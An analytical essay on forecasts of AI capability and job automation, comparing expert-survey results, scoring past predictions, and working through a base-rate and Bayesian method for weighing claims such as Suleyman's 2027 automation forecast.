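*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. Each person received a random selection of questions, so the researchers could compare how similar groups answered different wordings.

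One group predicted when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another predicted when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

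Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 10% and 50%.

| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

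In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for machines doing every occupation was 69 years later than the 50% date for machines doing every task. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and the date for every task moved 13 years earlier, so the wording of the question made about five times as much difference as an eventful year of AI progress. The definitions don't justify this gap, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation made up of those tasks. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

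Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the order of the questions may be part of it. Respondents in the occupation group first estimated when truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers would be automated, then did the same for an occupation they expected to be among the last. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports median answers of 10, 13.5, 30, 50 and 100 years, in that order. The same group's median for full automation was 90 years, compared with 40 years in the group that considered tasks. Everyone in the occupation group answered the questions about specific occupations first, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of wording.

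Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest other explanations in an earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have ignored the instruction about adoption. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the second mistake when it describes the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The question was only about whether people could build the machines.

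Respondents also misjudged which jobs would be hard to automate. In 2023, they most often named computing or mathematical jobs as the last to be automated (91 answers), ahead of scientists (77) and health practitioners (56). Three years later, AI was writing most of the code at some companies and had solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

Earlier surveys used easier definitions. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined high-level machine intelligence as being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts made the definition stricter in 2016, partly because it feared that people had taken the older one to mean a fairly low level of performance. The median forecast under the stricter definition was 2057, while earlier surveys had given dates between 2035 and 2050. Much of this difference may come from the change in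 definition rather than from researchers becoming more pessimistic.

### Asking for a year or a probability

Half of the respondents gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. These are two ways of asking about the same belief, but in 2023 the 50% date for every task was 17 years away with the first and 34 years away with the second.

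The ten-year period for the 2016 probabilities ended in mid-2026, so we can now measure how this affected accuracy. The table covers four mental tasks that AI had achieved by then. For people who gave years, the ten-year probability is estimated by linear interpolation between the medians. For example, the median respondent gave a high-school history essay a 50% chance within 7 years and a 90% chance within 15, which implies 65% at 10 years.

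| Task | Probability given directly | Probability implied by the years | Brier score, direct | Brier score, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 50% | 65% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Write simple Python code | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 25% | 65% | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam maths competition | 5% | 7% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
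| Average | | | 0.49 | 0.34 |

On the essay, the same population did much better than a coin flip with one wording and much worse with the other. Asking for years tends to produce earlier dates, which helps when the event happens but doesn't make forecasts more accurate in general. For beating the best Go players after only as many practice games as those players have played, the direct answer was 10%, while the answers in years implied about 55%. If no system had done that by mid-2026, the direct answer would score 0.01 and the implied one 0.30, where lower is better.

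### Narrow milestones and their definitions

The 2016 survey covered 32 narrow tasks, and the 2023 survey added seven. The next table compares the 50% dates for six of these 39 tasks with what happened. The Millennium Prize task is from 2023 and the others are from 2016.

| Milestone | Forecast year | Outcome | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2024 | By 2024, for widely spoken languages | True on time | About 1 |
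| Simple Python code | 2024 | By 2022 | True sooner than forecast | At most 0.8 |
| Telephone banking | 2024 | No public comparison settles it | Cannot be scored | – |
| High-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | True sooner than forecast | 0.7 |
| Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 | True sooner than forecast | 0.3 |
| Solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2050 | September 2026 | True sooner than forecast | 0.1 |

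Whether the translation forecast was accurate depends on the definition used. The abstract of the 2017 paper reported that AI would "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024, but respondents had forecast only that it would match a fluent amateur. The forecast came true by the amateur standard, but it would be much harder to defend as the abstract worded it.

The telephone banking milestone required a system to serve customers as well as human operators do, without annoying them more. The trouble that Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had with AI customer service suggests that no system had reached it in practice. But the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to try, and nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done.

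The definition required an essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. That meets the definition if the detectors check for copied text, but perhaps not if they also check for AI writing.

The Python question was unusually clear: the system had to write readable code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, given a description of a sorted list and some examples. The Millennium Prize question was also clear. It required AI to solve one of a list of problems without further human input, which closely matches how OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

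These six milestones are all mental work, so they make the respondents look more cautious than they were overall. Levermore (2023) scored all 32 of the original tasks as of February 2023. He judged that ten had happened, while the forecasts implied about nine, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the median forecasts. Moving every date 1.5 times further away or closer made the score worse. AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics, so the errors partly cancelled out.

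Even this score depends on the method. Levermore rounded each probability down to the nearest one that respondents had stated. They gave Python a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he used 10% for 5.5 years, which scores 0.81. A straight line between the two points gives 24% and a score of 0.57. He also changed his verdicts on two tasks shortly after publishing, and the overall score moved from 0.19 to 0.21. One of these tasks required AI to explain its moves in any game in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* thought ChatGPT had this skill, because it explained its chess moves well until it started making illegal ones. The wording favours a "true" verdict because an explanation can feel complete and still be wrong.

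### Other differences in wording

Economists' forecasts may change little even when they assume much faster AI progress. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports a March 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues. The economists expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.2% in 2050 if AI progressed slowly, and to 55.0% if it progressed rapidly. The two forecasts for 2050 differ by only about four percentage points. The economists were very unsure about the rapid case, with a range from 45.5% to 61.0%.

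A task is also easier to automate than the job that contains it. AI Impacts warns that the "math research" milestone meant proving publishable theorems, not replacing mathematicians, and so should not be compared directly with the forecast for AI researchers. Similarly, trucks now make some commercial trips without a driver, but the survey milestone was for machines to do the whole occupation better and more cheaply. The median forecast for that was ten years, or mid-2026, and it has not happened. The paper's averaged curves gave 2027, so that forecast is still open.

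Percentages are often ambiguous because the forecaster doesn't say what they are a percentage of, as with Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* gives the example of experts estimating that 47% of the time spent washing dishes could be automated within ten years. That could mean that robots do all the washing in 47% of homes, or that every home saves 47% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's 23% for rapid AI progress is ambiguous too. An expert could give that answer because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030, or because they saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would.

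A forecast that gives a range of dates is hard to disprove early. Suppose someone gave a 50% chance to Amodei's May 2025 forecast of mass job losses in one to five years, spread evenly over that period. After 18 months without such losses, they should still give it 47%. A range is more useful with probabilities attached, as in the surveys, because an outcome outside the 10% to 90% range is then evidence against the forecaster. Without probabilities, whether a forecast is judged correct can depend on the deadline chosen, as with the popular version of Frey and Osborne's estimate.

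Forecasters also tend to do better when they can extrapolate from past numbers. Miles Brundage, who later made the bet with Gary Marcus, scored his own AI forecasts for 2017 in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) and got a Brier score of 0.22. He did best on familiar subjects and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a field was "hot". The AI Digest survey fits this pattern. Respondents were fairly close on most benchmarks, but their results on OpenAI's risk ratings were mixed, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

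Part of this advantage comes from the scoring. A forecast of 88% on a benchmark that reaches 81% is nearly right, while a forecast that a theorem will be proved in 2025 is wrong if the proof comes in 2026. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* reports that Metaculus forecasters still beat naive baselines on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 numerical ones. Forecasts of a series also sometimes missed by a lot. Forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025 and the first big jump on the MATH benchmark.

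### Verdicts by link in the chain

The next table groups the 36 settled forecasts counted earlier according to the link each concerns. It also separates out those with a stated measure, such as a test score, a countable quantity or an event outsiders could recognise. It leaves out the extra survey milestones scored above, which would add four to "true sooner".

| Link | Measure named | Settled | True on time | True sooner | True later | Not true |
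|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability | No | 13 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Task share | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Task share | No | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Headcount | Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Headcount | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Economy-wide employment | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Economy-wide employment | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside the chain | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
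| Outside the chain | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two forecasts outside the chain are Jenkins's on bank branches and the 1966 commission's on technical progress. Some of the sorting required judgment. Amodei's two forecasts about code count as having no measure because he didn't say whose code he meant, while Forrester's forecast that 6% of US jobs would be lost counts as having one, although it could mean gross or net losses.

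Of the 23 capability forecasts, 18 came true, but only five on time. Eight events came sooner than forecast, and ten forecasts were too early. All 11 forecasts about task share, headcount or employment failed because they predicted more automation than happened.

Forecasts about jobs were no more accurate when they named a measure. All ten capability forecasts with a measure eventually came true, compared with eight of the 13 without one, but the difference may be mostly due to timing. Nine of the ten with a measure date from 2021 or later, when AI was improving quickly, while eight of the 13 without one date from 2016 or earlier.

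The count does not show that employment is harder to forecast than capability, because nearly all the job forecasts predicted large losses. Modest forecasts could do well, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2014 projection for translators and interpreters did, but the table omits that projection because it has no verdict. It also omits the vaguest forecasts, which nobody could score. The 11 failed forecasts are not all independent, because Citi and Amodei each made two of them. Some could still come true late, as the chess forecast did.

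## How much weight to give a bold short-horizon claim

Enough past forecasts have been settled to support a rough procedure for judging a new one. The probabilities it produces are illustrative, because the samples are small and another person sorting the same forecasts would get slightly different counts.

### The procedure

The first step is to split the claim into the four links (capability, task share, headcount and economy-wide employment) and drop any the speaker did not assert.

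The second step gives each remaining link a base rate. The plain success rate is misleading when there are few cases. None of the three settled forecasts about task share came true, but that doesn't mean a fourth has no chance. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace handles this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After $s$ successes in $n$ cases, the estimate is

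$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

This is the right answer for someone who starts by thinking every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Three failures in three cases give a 20% chance of success in the next case, and no cases give 50%.

The third step multiplies the probabilities of the four links. Each probability must be conditional on the previous link holding, but raw success rates from the record are not. For example, a forecast of job losses can fail because the machine never worked, and that failure is already counted under the capability link. Multiplying the four raw rates counts such failures twice and gives about 0.3%, which is too low. The rates for the last two links should therefore come from cases in which machines had taken over much of the work.

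| Link | Cases | Came true by the deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 23 forecasts | 13 | 0.56 |
| Task share, given capability | 3 forecasts | 0 | 0.20 |
| Headcount, given task share | 5 workplaces or occupations | 2 | 0.43 |
| Economy-wide employment, given headcount | None | – | 0.50 |

The 0.56 overstates how often bold speakers are right, because eight of the 13 successes were events that came sooner than forecasters, often cautious panels, had predicted. Without those eight, the figure is 0.35. The 0.20 is already roughly conditional, since some teams at Anthropic had AI writing 90% of their code when the industry-wide forecast failed.

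The five headcount cases are known examples, not a proper sample. Staff numbers fell sharply in two of them, iKang's radiologists and Salesforce's support staff, but not among Vancouver's radiologists, Anthropic's engineers or American bank tellers up to 2004. A McKinsey survey gives a similar proportion. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and that 14% said in the next survey that it had. Even if every company that shrank had expected to, only about 44% of those expectations came true.

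The fourth step is to stretch the deadline. Capability forecasts that came true late took between 1.4 times the forecast period, for Zuckerberg's AI engineer, and about 4 times, for chess. The recent ones are at the low end, so doubling the period is a reasonable guess. For forecasts of task share, tripling it is a better guess, because AI probably reached 90% of merged code at Anthropic after about three times the forecast period and still hasn't across the industry. Headcount forecasts give only lower bounds on the delay. A stretched date is a guess about when the event will happen if it happens at all, because a forecast that never comes true has no final delay.

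### Testing the procedure on later forecasts

A fair test uses base rates from early forecasts to predict the fate of later ones.

By the start of 2014, only one forecast about task share or jobs had been settled, Leontief and Duchin's on clerical work, which failed. The rule would have given the next such forecast a 33% chance of coming true. All ten later forecasts failed, so giving each one 33% has a Brier score of 0.11, much better than the 0.25 for giving each one 50%.

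The procedure did badly on capability. By the end of 2020, seven capability forecasts had been settled and only one had come true on time, so the procedure gave later ones a 22% chance. Of the 14 later capability forecasts, 11 came true on time, which makes the Brier score 0.49. Anyone who judged AI developers in 2021 by the failures of Simon and Minsky would have done worse than a coin flip. For this link, recent forecasts and current test results deserve more weight than the full record. The 14 later forecasts alone give 75%.

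### Suleyman's claim

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman forecast that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks and fully automate most of them by August 2027. That covers only capability and task share, which gives

$$0.56 \times 0.20 \approx 0.11.$$

Many people heard a larger claim. Fortune (2026) told its readers that law and business graduates had 18 months before they were out of luck. Suleyman went the other way in June and spoke only of mundane tasks, according to Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*. The version in which mass unemployment follows needs all four links:

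$$0.56 \times 0.20 \times 0.43 \times 0.50 \approx 0.024.$$

Doubling the 18 months puts human-level performance in February 2029, and tripling them puts automation in practice in August 2030. Suleyman's own dates are also getting later. In December 2026 he said that models would exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*). This is not strictly a postponement, because exceeding people is harder than matching them.

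The base rates are only a starting point, and there is direct evidence about both links. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues tested language models on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks from the O\*NET database. People with experience of each job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits. Among tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models reached that standard on about 60% in mid-2024 and just over 70% in late 2025.

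Failure rates were halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, success will reach about 83% by August 2027, which would satisfy "most" but not "all". Legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family, at 49.8% across all the models tested, and lawyers were the first profession Suleyman named. The tasks were also limited to those a language model could plausibly help with, and the answers were text. Even so, the probability for capability should be much higher than 0.56, perhaps 0.95 if usable text is the standard.

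Adoption data suggest a lower probability for the second link. Rike and Buchanan cite a PwC survey of 21,648 workers in August 2026, in which 53% of American employees used AI at least a few times a year and 32% used it often. Many of those employees don't have office jobs, but it is still hard to see how AI could be doing most of the work of lawyers and accountants on its own a year later. A probability of 0.03 seems more realistic than 0.20.

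The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Suleyman's claim (start 11%) | With mass unemployment (start 2.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.56 | 0.35 to 0.95 | 7% to 19% | 1.5% to 4.1% |
| Task share | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.60 | 2% to 34% | 0.4% to 7.2% |
| Headcount | 0.43 | 0.125 to 0.70 | – | 0.7% to 3.9% |
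| Economy-wide employment | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.80 | – | 1.2% to 3.8% |

The estimate is a product, so doubling any input doubles the result, and the most uncertain input matters most. That input is task share, whose plausible values differ by a factor of 20. Public debate focuses mostly on capability, but even complete certainty about capability would raise the chance that Suleyman's claim comes true only from 11% to 20%. Changing both inputs to fit the direct evidence gives 0.95 × 0.03, or about 3%.

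### What the claim itself adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which hearing a claim should change a listener's mind. If $T$ means that the forecast is true and $c$ that the speaker makes the claim, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid c)}{P(\text{not } T \mid c)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(c \mid T)}{P(c \mid \text{not } T)}.$$

How much a claim should change a listener's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if the forecast were true divided by the probability if it were false. Suppose a listener gives the forecast a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The head of an AI company might make the claim 80% of the time if the forecast is true and 60% of the time if it is false, because the claim attracts investors and customers either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, and the listener should move to 13%. If the speaker would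 make the claim regardless, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 10%.

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that speakers can make without giving anything up. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) traces the theory to Crawford and Sobel's 1982 work and describes later models in which speakers want the audience to think they are experts. That motive fits technology executives well, since investors and staff choose whom to follow partly by who seems to have the most foresight.

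A statement is stronger evidence when making it hurts the speaker. If someone would say a thing 30% of the time when it is true and only 3% when it is false, the ratio is 10, and the same listener should raise their estimate from 10% to 53%. The programmer Andrej Karpathy came close to this in 2025. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October and said they would take another decade to work, then wrote two months later that they were transforming programming. He had little reason to contradict himself so quickly unless the tools had improved. Peter McCrory's finding that AI had not raised unemployment deserves more weight for the same reason, because he works for Anthropic and its chief executive had warned of the opposite.

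Retreats by company heads are harder to interpret. Mousicos describes how several had softened their warnings about jobs by June 2026. One such admission would be unusual, but several together could also reflect a shared wish to calm a worried public. Altman's remark that his intuitions were wrong probably still deserves some weight, because it admits an error.

The base rates already reflect how much a typical claim counts as evidence, because they are calculated from forecasts that people actually made. Multiplying 11% by the likelihood ratio for a typical executive would count that evidence twice. The adjustment should reflect only how much more or less informative this speaker is than the usual forecaster.

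### Whether faster progress makes the record obsolete

Most of the failed forecasts about jobs date from before 2020, when machines could not write a usable report or program. Those failures may be a poor guide to systems whose time horizon doubles in under four months. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, a 27-hour horizon would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028. The procedure's poor score on capability supports this objection.

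Revenue is also growing quickly, which suggests that the gains are not confined to tests. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported in July 2026 that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown at an annualised 700% over six months. Companies don't usually spend tens of billions of dollars on something they find useless. AI may also be speeding up its own development, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop the acceleration. If all of this continues, there is no comparable case in the past.

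Wiblin takes the evidence seriously but gives four reasons why the time-horizon trend doesn't mean that AI is about to take everyone's jobs:

- The tasks are well-specified software work, which is probably what AI does best.
- Coding is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of how researchers spend their time.
- The people METR timed were new to the code. Someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases, which would make the AI look much less impressive.
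- A 50% success rate doesn't mean that every task works on the second try. METR's rule of thumb is that AI always succeeds at a third of such tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest.

The last reason matters most for automation, because an employer can't remove the staff if a third of the work never gets done. Naam also finds that the gap between benchmarks and real use is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that AI completed reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied.

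Faster progress is a good reason to raise the capability input, but the result barely changes unless task share also speeds up. That has happened in software, where agents' share of new pull requests on GitHub more than doubled in six months. Someone who expects law and accounting to follow at that pace should use 0.60 for the second link, which gives Suleyman's claim a chance of about one in three. Optimists and sceptics therefore disagree mostly about whether other office work resembles programming. One difference is that programs can be tested automatically, while the quality of a contract may not become clear for years.

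### Whether company leaders know something others don't

Company leaders see models months before the public does, and outsiders cannot easily check what they have seen. For example, OpenAI had not released the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A sceptic who relies on published results is always slightly out of date, which could be a serious handicap in a field that moves this fast.

This is a good reason to listen to company leaders about capability, but people with access can still disagree or be uncertain about what they see. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted from the October 2026 assessment could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

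Amodei's forecast about code showed that seeing the models early helps little with the other links. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) argues that predictions of imminent automation underestimate what other people's jobs involve, and that more output could increase the need for coordination and decisions.

Employers are the people with inside knowledge of headcount. *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which nearly 6,000 executives in four countries said how AI had affected their own firms. More than 90% reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and on average they expected AI to cut their headcount by 0.7%. Employers can be wrong too, but in the McKinsey surveys they expected too many cuts.

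### Forecasts that come true late

A forecast that misses by a year or two can still be a useful warning. Someone who began a three-year law degree in September 2026 will graduate in 2029, so it makes little difference to them whether AI takes over routine legal work in 2027 or 2029. When the State of AI Report was wrong, it was more often about timing than direction. Scoring such forecasts as failures may lead people to ignore warnings that are mostly right.

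This objection is correct, and it is the reason for the fourth step. A student needs to know how likely the event is by the time it would affect them. For August 2030, capability could reasonably stay at 0.95, since Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 85% to 96% by 2030 even for work of average human quality. They call that an upper bound because it assumes that progress doesn't slow down. Task share is a guess, but 0.40 would not be absurd after three more years of adoption. Multiplying the two gives 38%, compared with 3% to 11% for Suleyman's own deadline. A listener can think the forecast is very unlikely to come true by 2027 and still plan for it to come true a few years later.

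A forecast can eventually come true and still be no use to people who planned around its date. Simon's forecast about chess took 40 years to come true instead of ten.

### The cost of ignoring a true warning

Some people would act on a forecast even if it probably won't come true, because being caught unprepared could be far worse than preparing for nothing. People buy fire insurance for the same reason. If a precaution costs $C$ and would save $L$ if the warning came true, it is worth taking when

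$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

By this rule, a 5% chance is enough to justify a cheap precaution. The procedure's first three links give about 5% for large cuts in office staff by August 2027. Suppose a marketing assistant can take a $2,000 course that would save her $60,000 in lost pay if she lost her job. The course is worth taking at any probability above 3.3%, so 5% is enough. Leaving for a trade might cost her $60,000 in lower pay and fees and save her $200,000 if the forecast came true, so it would need a probability of 30%. Even by 2030, the illustrative inputs give only about 16% (0.95 × 0.40 × 0.43), so she should take the course and stay in her job.

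The same reasoning applies to governments. Wage insurance that pays out only when people lose income costs little if the warning is false, while closing university courses is expensive and slow to reverse. Each false alarm also makes people less likely to believe the next warning, which the formula leaves out.

Heeding a false warning can do harm, as it did in radiology. Students who followed Hinton's advice to avoid the field gave up a well-paid career, and hospitals are now short of radiologists. A student would have needed to be very confident in his prediction to justify giving up that much pay.

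### Forecasts that change careers

People are already acting on these forecasts. In November 2026, according to SmarterArticles, the Guardian interviewed Americans who had left office careers because they expected AI to hollow out those careers. One was a software engineer who joined a city police force, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. Another left public relations after nearly ten years to study comparative literature. The Globe and Mail found similar cases in Canada in October, including a digital marketer who now runs a glass door and window repair company.

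Nobody knows how many people have done this. The Guardian presented its interviews as individual stories, and the survey figures mostly measure intentions. For example, in one survey of more than 3,000 white-collar workers, over 60% said they would consider a skilled trade.

The evidence is better for students. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* surveyed about 3,800 American students in October 2025, and 16% (21% of men and 12% of women) said they had already changed their field of study because of AI's potential impact. The students came from an opt-in online panel, so the true figure could be quite different.

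Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, found signs of the same movement in enrolment. Fewer students are taking computer science and more are choosing health professions, though AI is not the only reason. Applications to Teachers of Tomorrow, a teacher-training company, rose by 30% in 2026, and its chief executive said many applicants feared AI would eliminate their old jobs.

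Some of these people are responding to more than forecasts. A graphic designer in Ontario who became a personal trainer said he had seen AI devalue his work. Yoder also reports the Stanford researchers' newer estimate that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 19% relative to the least exposed, up from 16% in their previous estimate. A young person choosing between marketing and nursing therefore has a better reason to worry than one would conclude from the national unemployment rate.

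These decisions also make forecasts harder to score. If enough students avoid a profession, workers become scarce and their pay rises, so the forecast looks worse than it would have if nobody had believed it. But if an employer stops hiring juniors because AI is supposed to replace them, the same forecast looks better, even if the AI never does the work. Headcount statistics include both effects, and neither can be separated from automation itself in those figures.
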